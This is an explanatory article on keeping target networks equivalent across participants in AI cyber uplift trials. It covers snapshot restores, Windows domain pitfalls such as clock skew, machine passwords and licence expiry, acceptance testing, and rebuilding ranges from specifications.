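# Giving every participant the same target network in an AI uplift trial for cyber operations

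## What an uplift trial compares, and what counts as the same target

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. When the task is a cyber operation, volunteers attack a practice computer network, some with an AI system and some without, and the researchers compare how far the two groups get. Biologists, economists and software engineers run trials of the same kind. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and report that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI systems.

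The groups in the trial are called arms. Researchers assign people to arms at random so that skill and motivation are about equal in both. If nothing else differs between the arms, a difference in average score is then evidence of the AI system's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that both arms use the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the unassisted arm. Otherwise, the effect of a better interface could be mistaken for the effect of the AI. Likewise, if the AI-assisted participants happen to attack a slightly easier network, researchers will attribute the resulting difference in scores to the AI.

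### One participant's session

Suppose the practice network belongs to a fictional small company with a public web server, a file server, two staff workstations and a server that manages everyone's accounts. A participant is randomly assigned to the AI-assisted arm. She logs in from home to a starting machine that holds the attack tools she is allowed to use, reads a page of instructions and starts looking for machines that respond. She finds a flaw in the web server and uses it to reach a file containing a flag, a secret string she submits to prove that she completed the step. The web server also holds a staff password that works on the file server, where she can find the next flag and continue to the account server. Her score is the number of flags she submits before her time runs out, perhaps combined with how long each one took. The estimated uplift is the average score in her arm minus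 the average in the unassisted arm.

Outside AI research, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, has used sessions like these to study how attackers make decisions. In one experiment, each participant logged in remotely to a separate copy of a network with several subnets (IARPA, 2025). The organisers did not let participants bring their own tools or scripts, because these would have added another difference between participants. In another experiment, IARPA gave 20 professional attackers starting credentials and two eight-hour days each (IARPA, 2025). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI uplift trial with 157 participants and three attack chains.

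A cyber range is an isolated network of emulated machines, built for practising or studying attack and defence. The target is the complete emulated network that one participant attacks in one session, and each machine in it is a host. Most hosts are virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. Each has its own operating system and disk, and several share one physical server. Some ranges instead use containers, which share an operating system. Containers need fewer computing resources and less time to start than virtual machines, but a fault in the shared system can affect all of them.

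Range staff have two main ways to give the next participant a fresh target. They can restore each virtual machine after every session from a snapshot, which is a saved state of its disk and sometimes its memory. They can also rebuild the network from infrastructure as code, which is a set of files that software uses to build and configure the whole network without manual steps. Restoring a snapshot also restores any mistakes saved in it. If the code downloads software during the build, a network rebuilt in March may have newer versions than one built in January.

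The full cycle has more stages than either method suggests. *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow*, a position paper by Urias, Stout and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how the US Defense Department's National Cyber Range worked in 2018. Staff wrote a test specification and drew machines from a common pool. Software wired and configured them, the event ran, and another tool wiped the hardware and returned it to the pool. A trial with 150 participants needs 150 fresh targets, whether its staff repeat the cycle or run copies side by side. Any of these targets can drift, meaning that an unintended change makes it differ from its specified starting state.

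### Three meanings of "the same target"

Attacking "the same network" can mean that every participant's target started with identical files on its disks. It can also mean that the same attack path was open to everyone and the services along it worked, or that the targets were equally difficult, so that comparable people would score equally well on average. A trial can achieve one of these without the others.

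They also call for different checks. Software can compare disks file by file in minutes. To test the path, staff can run a reference solution, a script that carries out the whole intended attack and shows that the target can be solved. Neither check measures difficulty, which depends on the people attempting the target. Researchers can't simply have the same person try two targets, because solving the first affects how that person approaches the second. They have to compare groups instead, and detecting small differences between groups takes many participants.

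Urias and colleagues describe a deployment in which many of the newly installed virtual machines were cut off from the rest. Everything worked as expected once staff moved the machines onto a single physical server, and they traced the fault to unreliable underlying network switching. Urias and colleagues report no change to what the machines contained, so a file-by-file comparison could have found the two deployments identical even though the network in the first was faulty.

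Designers may also do the opposite and deliberately give participants different data that serves the same purpose. A variant is a version of the target with different details that is meant to be equally difficult. One reason to use variants is that a password one participant shares won't work for a friend who has a different variant. IARPA documents a hacking game with an A and a B version of each challenge. In one challenge, some participants playing version A receive an administrator password that ends in 44, on a network where only one port number contains a 4. Version B has a password with a 9 in it and only one network address that contains a 9. The digit presumably serves as bait in both versions, but attackers tend to survey addresses before they probe ports, so they may see the bait earlier in version B. Only data from participants could show whether that changes anyone's score.

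Two variants of a target in an uplift trial might be equally hard for unassisted people but differ in difficulty for people with an AI system. For example, the system might handle the software package on one web server better than the package on another. A pilot test with only unassisted volunteers would not reveal this difference.

How similar two targets must be depends on the outcome being measured. In *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, Tarman, Rollins and colleagues (2021) ran the same scripted scan of 24 emulated industrial devices on two testbeds. The testbed at Sandia was built from virtual machines, and the one at Texas A&M University was built from containers. They ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how many network ports the scan had found at each second. With a fixed scanning order and no lost packets, the two testbeds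 gave identical counts throughout, although their machines, addresses and underlying technology differed.

The intrusion detector's alert times gave a less clear-cut result. In the fixed-order runs with the faster scan, the two testbeds' times differed by only milliseconds, but they clustered so tightly that, on a standard statistical test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was practically zero. In the slower scenario, with random order and packet loss, alert times differed by tens of seconds, but the same test gave a probability of 0.155, too high to call the testbeds different. Participants in an eight-hour session would not notice a difference of milliseconds. A trial's organisers therefore need to set a tolerance in units that matter to the score, such as minutes or flags, before they test whether two targets are statistically distinguishable. The study had no human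 participants, so it does not provide a tolerance for them.

### How a difference between targets enters the result

Random differences between participants' target networks add noise. Suppose that in one session out of ten, in either arm, a broken service keeps the participant from capturing a flag she would otherwise have captured. Both averages fall by a tenth of a flag, so the gap between them doesn't change, but scores vary more within each arm, which makes the estimate less certain. In the terms of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, this harms a study's statistical conclusions but not its causal logic. Adding participants can make up for it, but they are hard to recruit. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median number of participants was 110.

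If the fault affects one in ten unassisted sessions and no AI-assisted ones, it adds a spurious tenth of a flag to the measured uplift. Enlarging the trial makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The organisers can introduce it unintentionally. The AI-assisted arm needs a connection to the model, so they may put its sessions on a different server. Or they may run one arm in the first week and the other in the second, after an update. Sessions that share a build, a server or a day form a batch, and whenever batches line up with arms, a difference between batches is also a difference between arms. Randomly assigning people to arms does not prevent this, because the target they attack still depends on the organisers' timetable.

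Noise and bias are harder to separate than these two cases suggest, because a fault that is equally common in both arms can still shrink the uplift estimate. A fault deep in the network affects only the results of participants who would otherwise have got that far, so it lowers the success rate more in the arm that has more of them. Suppose half of the AI-assisted participants and a tenth of the unassisted ones would capture the fourth flag on a working target, an uplift of 40 percentage points. If a fault blocks that flag in one session out of ten in both arms, the rates fall to 45 and 9 per cent and the uplift falls to 36 points.

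Leftover state consists of files, accounts, logs or access that an earlier user left in a target. It matters because the comparison between arms assumes that a participant's score depends only on her own assignment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other may share information about the task, which can amount to indirect AI assistance for the unassisted group. A badly cleaned target passes on the same help without any conversation. If an AI-assisted participant creates an administrator account on the file server and an unassisted one finds it the next morning, the AI system has raised both scores and the measured uplift shrinks. If the order is reversed, the unassisted participant's work raises the assisted participant's score and the measured uplift grows. The direction of the error depends on who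 follows whom, so a schedule that alternates the arms in a fixed order can bias the result.

Traces of an earlier run can also remain in a running program's memory, where a comparison of stored files would not find them. At first the results from Sandia and Texas A&M disagreed markedly. The two teams exchanged alert files and traffic recordings and found that one team restarted the intrusion detector between runs and the other left it running. The detector kept a count in memory of rejected connections over a 60-second window and raised an alert when there were more than five, so traffic from one run could change the timing of alerts in the next. Once both teams restarted the detector between runs, their results matched much more closely.

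### Why a company network is harder to hold constant than one machine

Many hacking exercises use a single vulnerable machine, with one disk to restore and a few services to test. A company network has more of both. If each host starts correctly 99 times in 100, independently of the others, then all the hosts in a ten-host target start correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and roughly one session in ten begins with something wrong. The hosts also have to work together. Ten hosts make 45 pairs, and most pairs never need to communicate, but the attack path consists of those that do. A password found on one machine has to work on another, which has to be reachable and running.

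Urias and colleagues call cyber networks "extremely non-deterministic, complex systems" because security depends on how correctly developers and users have set things up, and tiny errors can have disproportionate effects. That describes sensitivity more than chance, since a network with the same small error should fail in the same way each time. Tarman and colleagues list differences that can change a result even when everyone has followed the instructions, including imperfectly synchronised clocks, different software for running virtual machines, and random number seeds (the starting numbers that determine a random generator's output) that the experimenter does not control. A multi-host target is exposed to both problems, because an error on one host can spoil a step on another and the timing between hosts can vary from run to run.

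The best evidence in the position paper is its list of failures. In one event, several organisations supplied parts of a network, and the people who joined the parts changed settings without logging the changes. The running network no longer matched what the suppliers had sent, and staff had to reload machine images several times. In another, some 20 people shared a single Windows login server, and somebody had to keep logging off disconnected users to free memory. Elsewhere, field engineers typed in device configurations line by line. Most of these faults arose where machines, or the teams responsible for them, had to work together, and a single practice machine has few such points.

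Urias and colleagues show that such faults occur among professionals with expensive equipment, but they give no failure rates, so we cannot estimate from their anecdotes how often a trial should expect one. They also do not compare networks with single machines. Their events were large exercises with many contributing organisations, whereas one team can run a trial on a dozen virtual machines.

Isolated machines are harder to detect in an uplift trial than in those exercises, where the staff who found them knew which machines should respond. A trial participant doesn't know this, and on a network built to be attacked, an unresponsive host looks much like one with a good firewall. She will probably mistake the fault for a defence, spend half an hour on it and move on without reporting anything.

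## Restoring a small company network from snapshots

This example uses a fictional company with five Windows virtual machines. A domain controller stores everyone's accounts and checks their passwords when they log in. A file server and a database server hold the company's records, and two employees have workstations. Range staff build this network, plant the flags and take snapshots on Sunday 1 March 2026. From the next day, they restore the network for one new participant every working day. The 130th and last session falls on Friday 28 August, 180 days after the snapshots. The snapshots don't change in that time, but parts of Windows depend on the date, so the network restored in August can work differently from the one restored in March.

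### What a snapshot saves

A virtual machine's disk is a file on the physical server. When staff take a disk snapshot, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) stops changing that file and writes all later changes to a second one. To revert, it discards the second file and starts an empty one, which usually takes seconds. A memory snapshot also saves the state of the machine's memory and processor, so after a revert the machine resumes where it left off, with programs open and users logged in. This avoids most start-up faults, but everything in memory, including the clock, continues from the moment of the snapshot. If staff save only the disk of a running machine, it will later start as if it had lost power.

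A full clone is a complete copy of the original disk. A linked, or copy-on-write, clone reads from a shared original and stores only its own changes, so staff can make one quickly. Microsoft's *Virtualizing domain controllers with Hyper-V* advises against copy-on-write disks for domain controllers because they can reduce performance.

*Architecture of an Efficient Environment Management Platform for Experiential Cybersecurity Education* (2025) describes four commands that instructors at the Illinois Institute of Technology use to give each student a separate practice network. Template saves a finished machine in a form that can be copied quickly, and can remove its network adapters so that the copies do not stay attached to the designers' network. Clone makes one student's machines, connects them to their own virtual switch and can take an initial snapshot. Revert returns the machines to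 that snapshot. Purge deletes them, along with the student's account and switch.

Cloning a network of six Linux machines took about 15 seconds on average over ten runs, and the instructors made 55 such networks in 14 minutes and 26 seconds. Automated reverting was about 100 times faster than reverting by hand, although the manual times are rough stopwatch estimates. The paper also claims that the copies match their definitions exactly, but its measurements end when the management software has finished its changes, so they do not show whether the services inside the machines were working. The timed network also had no Windows domain, where one machine's saved state has to agree with another's.

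The restored machines can easily have mismatched records if staff take their snapshots at different times. Suppose staff save the database server at noon, an administrator changes its service account password at one o'clock, and staff save the domain controller at two. After every restore, the database server will try to log in with the old password and the controller will reject it, even though neither disk contains a damaged file. Staff can prevent this by shutting down all five machines before taking the snapshots and always restoring them together. Rickard Nobel AB describes this practice for labs with several domain controllers.

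### The restore in order

Staff isolate each copy of the company's network before starting its machines. The copies have the same machine names, addresses and accounts, so two copies on one network would interfere with each other. Microsoft tells administrators to put a test copy of a domain controller on a separate network from the original. Isolation also stops Windows from downloading updates, which are a larger problem for networks that staff rebuild from code.

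With all five machines off, they then revert each one to its snapshot and set the clocks, starting with the domain controller's. Microsoft's *Windows Time service tools and settings* explains that computers in a domain take their time from a hierarchy of domain controllers by default. A lone controller is at the top of that hierarchy, so any error in its clock spreads to the other four machines.

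Once the controller's clock is right, staff start its directory service, which manages the accounts. After the service accepts a test login, they start the file server and the database server, then the workstations. Finally, they test the target network and release it by connecting the participant's starting machine.

Starting all five machines at once can leave the database unavailable. If the database program runs under a domain account and its server is ready before the domain controller, Windows can't check the account's password and the program fails to start. It stays off unless someone has configured it to retry. The server still responds on the network, so a participant who scans it may reasonably conclude that it has no database. The fault can also be intermittent, because the controller may be ready first when the physical server is quiet but not when it is busy. Waiting for a successful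 login is therefore safer than waiting for a fixed number of minutes.

### Clocks that disagree

Windows domains use a login protocol called Kerberos, which time-stamps each request so that an eavesdropper can't record it and send it again later. By default, the controller tolerates a difference of five minutes between its clock and the client's, according to Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization*. Because only the difference matters, all five machines can still log in to one another if they resume in August with their clocks at noon on 1 March.

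Problems start when only some of the clocks are corrected. Hypervisors can set a virtual machine's clock from the physical server, and Microsoft recommends turning this feature off for domain controllers. If staff follow that advice but leave the feature on for the workstations, then after a restore from memory snapshots the workstations' clocks can read August while the controller's reads March. Kerberos logins then fail. Some connections may fall back on an older protocol and keep working, which makes the fault harder to recognise.

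The Windows time service may not correct this. According to Microsoft's *How to configure the Windows Time service against a large time offset*, ordinary domain members accept a correction of any size by default, while domain controllers since Windows Server 2008 accept at most 48 hours. A controller discards any larger correction and logs it as too big. Microsoft's *Configuring the Time Service* recommends this precaution so that one wrong clock does not throw off the others. After the second day of the trial, a controller that resumes from memory will reject the correct time, and the members may set their clocks back to March to match it, so staff have to set the controller's clock directly.

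### Machine passwords

Each computer in a domain has its own account and password, separate from its users' accounts. By default, Windows changes this password every 30 days. *Machine Account Password Process* (Singh, 2009) explains that the computer initiates the change and that the domain controller does not enforce an expiry date. A machine that has been off for three months can therefore still log in. Soon after it starts, it replaces the old password, and if it can't reach a controller, it tries again every 15 minutes.

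In the illustrated trial, the five machines continue to trust one another as long as staff restore them together. But from 31 March at the latest, each machine changes its password near the start of every session. Some may do so from the first day, because their passwords could already have been weeks old when staff took the snapshots. If the attack path includes stealing a machine's password, a stolen password that worked throughout a session in early March might stop working partway through one in April.

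Reverting only one machine is riskier. Suppose staff leave the controller running and revert only a workstation, whose saved password is A. In the first session after the 30 days have passed, the workstation changes its password to B. The next day's revert restores A, but the workstation can still log in because the controller also stores the previous password. The workstation then changes its password to C, so the controller now stores C and B. On the third day, the revert restores A again, which matches neither, and the workstation should fail to log in. Microsoft's *Use Netdom.exe to reset machine account passwords* describes this two-password limit, and Microsoft's *Active Directory has a newer password value than the client device* lists reverting to an old snapshot as a cause of such failures.

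Staff can turn off the password changes. Microsoft's *Domain member*, a page on this setting, generally advises against doing so because a stolen password would work for longer. It makes a possible exception for virtual desktops that start every session from the same read-only image, which is close to what a trial does. The added security risk is acceptable for a practice target if every participant gets the same setting.

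### Directory rollback and its safeguard

Companies often have two or more domain controllers that copy changes to each other. Each controller numbers its own changes, and its partner records the highest number it has received. In an example from Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture*, an administrator takes a snapshot when a controller has reached change 100. The controller then adds 100 users, reaches change 200 and sends everything to its partner. If the administrator restores the snapshot, the controller will number its next change 101. Its partner already has a change 101 from that controller, so it ignores the new one.

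This is called update sequence number (USN) rollback. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* says it is hard to notice because the partner appears up to date and the usual monitoring tools report no error. The most common symptom is that a new account or password exists on one controller but not the other.

Windows Server 2012 introduced a safeguard for domain controllers restored from snapshots. A hypervisor that supports the safeguard gives each virtual machine an identifier, the VM-Generation ID, and changes it whenever someone restores a snapshot. The controller compares this identifier with a copy in its database. If they differ, the controller gives its database a new identity, so that its partner treats the reused update numbers as new. It also discards its reserved block of numbers for identifying new accounts and fetches a new copy of SYSVOL, the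 shared folder that holds the domain's policies and login scripts.

The illustrated company has only one domain controller, so rollback can't occur. But the safeguard still runs after every restore, and the controller has no partner from which to fetch SYSVOL. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration* warns administrators not to restore all of a domain's controllers at once, because SYSVOL replication then stops while each controller waits for an authoritative copy. This warning arguably applies to restoring the company's only controller.

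Backup software vendors report different outcomes from restoring a lone domain controller. In versions from Windows 2000 to 2008 R2, Veritas observed that the shared folders can be missing afterwards (*Sysvol or Netlogon shares do not work after disaster recovery*). Veeam says the controller restarts automatically and then works. Both describe restoring from a backup, and the Veritas cases predate the safeguard, so neither account shows what happens after restoring a snapshot. Staff need to test that on their own hypervisor.

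With two controllers, the safeguard can cause the fault itself. If staff shut down the whole network before taking the snapshots and restore everything together, both controllers return to a moment when they agreed, so nothing needs repair. Rickard Nobel AB points out that the automatic repair may then interfere with the lab. The safeguard can also fail to run when it is needed, if staff restore one controller and its identifier stays the same. Dell's *NVP-vProxy* documents a backup tool that leaves the identifier unchanged, and Dirteam's *Active Directory Virtualization Safeguards with VM-GenerationID on VMware vSphere* (2019) notes that the safeguard also misses changes made directly to the underlying storage.

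Restoring a controller from a memory snapshot requires one more step. Microsoft says staff have to restart the controller's directory service before it will request a new block of account numbers. If they forget, the controller may be unable to create accounts. A participant who has earned administrator rights and tries to add an account would then get an error unrelated to her skill.

### Passwords, certificates and licences that expire

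User passwords can expire too. Microsoft's *Maximum password age* suggests a limit of 30 to 90 days for organisations that still make passwords expire. Suppose the designers set a database password on 1 March with a 60-day limit and leave it in a document on the file server for participants to find. It works for the first 43 participants. From 30 April Windows requires a new password at login, so the old one no longer works for the remaining 87. The designers can prevent this by setting the passwords for such accounts never to expire.

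The expiry date of a certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity, depends on who issued it, so staff have to list every certificate in the target network and compare its expiry date with the date of the last planned session. Once a certificate expires, some programs won't connect, while others show a warning or ignore the expiry. A participant's route into the network may therefore fail with one attack tool and still work with another.

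Free evaluation copies of Windows Server run for 180 days, but they shut down automatically unless someone activates them over the internet within the first ten, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2025 download*. Staff must therefore activate the machines before isolating them from the internet. The same problem has delayed professional exercises. Urias and colleagues describe a device on a network with no internet connection whose licence could only be activated online.

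The 180-day evaluation period starts at installation. If staff installed Windows two weeks before taking the snapshots, the licences expire in mid-August, with about ten sessions remaining. In *Does Windows Server Evaluation officially shut down every hour*, Kosuru (2026) quotes a log message from an expired copy stating that the system will shut down every hour. In the accepted reply, an independent adviser on Microsoft's forum confirms this but adds that Microsoft has no separate page about it. The adviser also says that administrators may extend the period up to six times.

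### Address leases and overdue tasks

Many workstations lease their network address from a server for a limited time. If the lease has expired by the date of the session, the workstation requests a new one and may receive a different address. A participant can search for the machine again, but a reference solution with the old address written into it will fail. The Illinois instructors' platform can assign fixed addresses, although one of its methods works only on Linux and similar systems.

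Scheduled tasks depend on the date as well. Windows can run a missed task as soon as possible after the machine starts. If the file server should have made a backup every night since 1 March, a backup may start just as the participant logs in and slow the server down. A clean-up task that deletes files older than 30 days is worse, because from 31 March it may remove the document that contains the planted password.

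The table shows when these faults can first appear if staff leave the defaults in place and set the clocks to the true date.

| Time since the snapshots | Date | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 March | Overdue tasks run during the session, and short address leases have run out. Machines whose passwords were already 29 days old change them. |
| Over 2 days | from 3 March | A controller that resumes from memory rejects the correct time. |
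| 30 days | 31 March | All machines now change their passwords at the start of a session. Planted passwords with a 30-day limit stop working. |
| 30 to 90 days | April and May | Planted passwords with longer limits expire. |
| 180 days | 28 August | Evaluation licences have expired, and the servers shut down every hour. |

The table omits two faults because they can occur in any session. Kerberos logins fail when clocks are more than five minutes apart, and services can start in the wrong order.

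### Freezing the clock, shifting it or renewing the snapshots

Staff can set the target's clocks to nine o'clock on Monday 2 March at the start of every session, whatever the real date. The clocks then run normally until the session ends. Nothing in the target ages between participants, and daylight-saving changes don't affect any session. But the target's clocks don't match those outside it, so researchers have to convert every time stamp before comparing the target's logs with their own recordings.

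A frozen date can also cause a fault only in the AI-assisted arm. The participant's starting machine must be set to the same date as the controller, or Kerberos will reject requests from her attack tools. If she also uses that machine to reach the AI system, its browser checks the certificate of the AI company's website against the wrong date. For example, if the trial runs in August and the machine is set to March, the browser will reject a certificate issued in June because it is not valid yet. The organisers can avoid this by giving participants in both arms a second computer with the true date and allowing only the assisted arm to use the AI system on it.

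Shifting the clock means setting all five machines forward to the true date before the directory service starts. Outside connections then work, and log timestamps need no conversion. But every fault in the table becomes possible, so staff have to extend or disable each time limit in advance, and they may miss one.

A third method is to renew the snapshots. Every four weeks, staff start the network, let the machines change their passwords, replace anything close to expiry, shut the network down and take a new set. This keeps the snapshots close to the true date. Over 26 weeks it produces seven sets, each of which needs testing, and staff might accidentally change a setting each time they make one. Each set is also a batch, so the organisers should assign participants to both arms within each set.

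Freezing the clock is the best choice for the illustrated trial because the network needs no outside services and a second computer costs less than seven rounds of testing. A target that depends on a live cloud service needs the true date, so the trial's staff would do best to shift the clock for each session and renew the snapshots before the first time limit they can't remove.

### An acceptance test before each session

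An acceptance test shows whether a restored target is fit for a participant. It begins with service checks on the participant's own copy. A script confirms that the five clocks agree and that each machine can log in to the controller. It also logs in with every planted account, opens the shared folders and runs a database query. Staff should write these checks while the designers are still available. In one exercise that Urias and colleagues describe, nobody understood how all the contributed systems worked together, which made it difficult to write proper function checks.

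The script can also search the Windows logs for known signs of trouble. Event 2095 indicates USN rollback, although newer entries may have overwritten it. Event 2213 records an unclean shutdown, which often stops SYSVOL replication, according to Microsoft's *How to troubleshoot missing SYSVOL and Netlogon shares*. Event 5823 means that a machine has changed its password, as Microsoft's *Data collection for troubleshooting secure channel issues* explains. This is normal on a company network, but if the trial has turned off password changes, it shows that the setting did not take effect.

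The second part compares configuration hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Staff record the hashes of the flags, planted documents, program files and exported settings when they approve the target, then calculate them again after each restore. They have to leave out files that change whenever Windows starts, such as logs. They also have to leave out the directory database, because the VM-Generation ID safeguard writes a new identity into it after every restore.

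Finally, staff run the reference solution on a separate copy so that the attack leaves nothing behind on the participant's network. They make two clones from the same template on the same physical server, attack one with the script, discard that clone, and give the untouched one to the participant. At the speed the Illinois instructors measured, 130 extra clones would add about 34 minutes of cloning to the whole trial. Starting Windows and running the attack will take much longer.

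Testing the sibling clone is a good way to find faults that both clones share, such as an expired password, but it can't detect a random fault in the participant's clone. If one start in ten fails independently, the participant still has a one in ten chance of a broken target after the sibling passes, unless the service checks catch the fault. As sibling runs accumulate, they give a better estimate of how common random faults are. If all 130 succeed, staff can be 95 per cent confident that the random failures the script would detect affect fewer than about 2.3 per cent of starts, which would still allow three broken sessions in the trial.

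A ten-minute test can also miss problems that appear later in the day. An expired server, for example, may pass at 8.30 and shut down at 9.00. Before the trial, staff should leave at least one sibling running for eight hours and repeat the checks throughout. Even then, they are testing a network that nobody is attacking, whereas each participant will start changing her network as soon as she logs in.

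The script tests only the route that staff know about. If a wrong setting opens a shortcut to the account server, the reference solution still succeeds and the service checks still pass. The hashes reveal the shortcut only if staff hashed that setting and the approved version did not already contain the mistake. The script also does not detect anything that might change how a person behaves. On a target with a shifted clock, the event logs jump from 1 March to the day of the session, a gap that Microsoft tells administrators to look for when they suspect someone has reverted a machine. A participant who reads those logs in early March will find a gap of a day or two, but one who reads them in August will find a gap of almost six months.

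## Rebuilding a range from a written specification

The company network in the previous example aged because staff kept restoring disks they had saved on 1 March. They could instead use infrastructure as code to build a new network for each participant from a written specification. Each build can have new certificates, machine passwords and licences, but two builds from the same specification can still differ.

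Most builds start from machine images, which are disk files with an operating system already installed. The specification then describes how the machines connect, which programs and settings each one needs, and which accounts, flags and weaknesses to plant.

### From text file to network in CyRIS

CyRIS is an open-source tool that builds training networks. Pham's thesis, *On Automatic Cyber Range Instantiation for Facilitating Security Training* (Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, 2017), describes how it works and includes a complete sample specification for a network with a desktop, a web server and a firewall between them.

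The file first specifies the physical server that will run the network, then lists the base images, each with its own tasks. On the desktop, CyRIS adds a user called daniel with the password JamesBond, changes the administrator's password, installs two programs and copies in a flag. It also makes 200 login attempts against daniel's account, so that the logs contain traces of an attack, and starts a harmless program that imitates malware by using 40 per cent of the processor. The last part of the file specifies the network layout and the number of copies. The sample specifies two copies, which makes six virtual machines.

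CyRIS starts the base images, carries out the tasks on them and then clones the finished machines. It gives each copy its own virtual switch with no route to the outside, works out the machines' addresses from the range's ID number and opens an encrypted connection for the trainee.

Because CyRIS installs the programs before it clones the machines, both copies start with the same software and logs. But the sample contains a script that runs after cloning. If such a script downloads anything, the copies may differ.

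Pham tested CyRIS on 30 physical servers. CyRIS built 600 single desktops in under 15 minutes and 300 two-machine networks in about 22 minutes, not counting the time to make the base images. The 2017 version could install content only on CentOS 7, a version of Linux, so it could not have built the Windows network in the previous example.

### Nearly 400 machines in 37 minutes

Yamin and Katt (2022), in *Modeling and Executing Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios in Cyber Ranges*, describe a generator they developed at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Before building anything, it can translate the specification into Datalog, a logic programming language, so that staff can check the design by querying which vulnerable machines an attacker could reach from a given starting point. Once the network is running, an automated attacker scans it and tries the planted weaknesses, much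 as a reference solution would.

For a course with 84 students, the generator built 19 team networks and one research network, with nearly 400 machines in total, in about 37 minutes. Yamin and Katt took this time from records of when OpenStack, the cloud software that ran the machines, started and finished creating them. They paused for a minute after each network, so about half of the 37 minutes may have been waiting.

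OpenStack's creation times leave out much of the work. Yamin and Katt estimate that collecting the operating systems and vulnerable programs takes a few hours to days, and that uploading the images takes minutes to hours. The creation times probably also exclude planting the weaknesses, because the generator does that over a remote connection after the machines exist. The cloud was also large and specially tuned, with 608 processors and 5.5 terabytes of memory.

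The test is good evidence that software can create enough machines for a trial in an hour, but it does not show that the 19 teams received equivalent networks. In two earlier exercises, some services stopped responding after repeated attacks, and staff fixed them on the spot. In a trial, a repair like this would change one participant's target partway through a session, so staff would need to record it.

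### Six runs of one exercise

*KYPO Cyber Range*, by Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, describes a range at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that creates isolated networks in a cloud. Between 2015 and 2017, the university used it to run the same exercise six times. Across those runs, about 120 learners defended a network of roughly 110 hosts.

Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* that repeat runs took much less effort than the first, and that organisers could skip the full rehearsal after one or two repeats. They recommend describing the machines in text files that an automation tool such as Ansible uses to configure them, because separate documentation soon goes out of date.

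This shows that a team can keep rebuilding a network of this size for two years. It is weaker evidence that the six networks were the same, because Vykopal and colleagues do not report comparing them. The organisers also used feedback from each run to improve the next, which is sensible in training, but in an uplift trial each improvement would start a new batch.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

KYPO is no longer in active development. Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* directs users to a compatible successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform. Another current tool is Ludus, which Palmer and Chen describe in a guide for the security company Elastic. It is open-source and sets up a range of several virtual machines with a single command.

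In June 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released *inspect-cyber 0.1.0*, a package for testing how well AI agents carry out cyber operations by themselves. According to AISI's announcement, *Inspect Cyber*, each test needs just two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines. Researchers can produce variants from these files and check that the task is solvable. The tool also supports human baselines, in which people attempt the same task. AISI has used it internally for ranges that imitate Windows domains and company networks, and offers plugins that run the machines as containers or virtual machines. The announcement gives no results from comparing one build with another.

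### Why the same files build different networks

Pham's sample specifies version 1.8.10 of Wireshark, a program for recording network traffic, but no version of the web server program, so CyRIS installs the newest. Suppose the trial in the previous example rebuilds its target every working day, and an update released on Monday 11 May changes a default setting that the attack's first step relies on. The last 80 participants then can't take that step, though the first 50 could. Staff can prevent this by pinning versions, which means writing an exact version number for every package, including those that other packages install automatically.

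Pinning a version only helps if staff can still download it. Pham points out that official repositories often remove old versions with known vulnerabilities, and a practice range may need those versions. Files that installation scripts download from other websites can also disappear, or change while their address stays the same. Staff therefore need a local mirror, a copy on their own server of everything the build downloads. They can then run the build without internet access to see which steps fail. The mirror also has to include shared configuration files. By default, Ansible's download command keeps any copy already on the computer, so two staff members can build from the same specification with different versions of these files.

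Base images can change without any edit to the specification. CyRIS finds each image through a file path, so if a colleague updates the image at that path, the next build will use the new version. To prevent this, staff can record an image digest, which is a hash of the whole image, in the specification and set the build to stop if the image doesn't match.

Each build also generates new values, such as encryption keys, machine identifiers and passwords. NSRC's *Proxmox VM lab*, a training exercise on virtual machines, tells students that their network card addresses and identifiers will differ from those on the page. Most of these differences won't affect an attack, but a different password can. Suppose the build picks a password from a public list of 10,000, and the participant's tool works through the list in order at 100 passwords a minute. The tool would take two minutes to find a password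 in position 200 and an hour and a half to find one in position 9,000.

A fixed seed makes the generator produce the same password in every build, as long as the generator's software and the order of requests to it don't change. Many programs that create encryption keys don't accept a seed, so staff should generate those keys once and copy them into each build. They should keep the keys for their own administrator access separate, because anyone can use a published seed to work out the values it produced.

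Finally, a build that runs several steps at once may finish them in a different order each time. If two scripts edit the same firewall setting, the last edit takes effect. CyRIS makes its login attempts from several parallel processes, so the log entries may appear in a different order in each build. Staff can run steps that affect the same file one after another, and reuse the log from an approved build instead of generating a new one.

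Some differences will remain despite these measures, so after each build a script should list the installed package versions, image digests, seeds and file hashes in a build manifest. Staff can compare this manifest with that of the approved build to find unexpected changes before a participant logs in, but they will miss changes to anything the manifest's designers didn't think to list.

### Rebuilding compared with restoring

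Restoring a snapshot is much faster than rebuilding from a specification. The Illinois instructors cloned six Linux machines in about 15 seconds, while CyRIS took just over 13 minutes to build four copies of a five-machine network. An older tool, Alfons, took 108 minutes for a similar set, although Pham suspects this included making the base images. Even at 13 minutes per target, 130 builds would need about 28 hours of unattended computing over six months. The difference in speed matters most when a target breaks shortly before a session, because staff can restore a snapshot while the participant waits.

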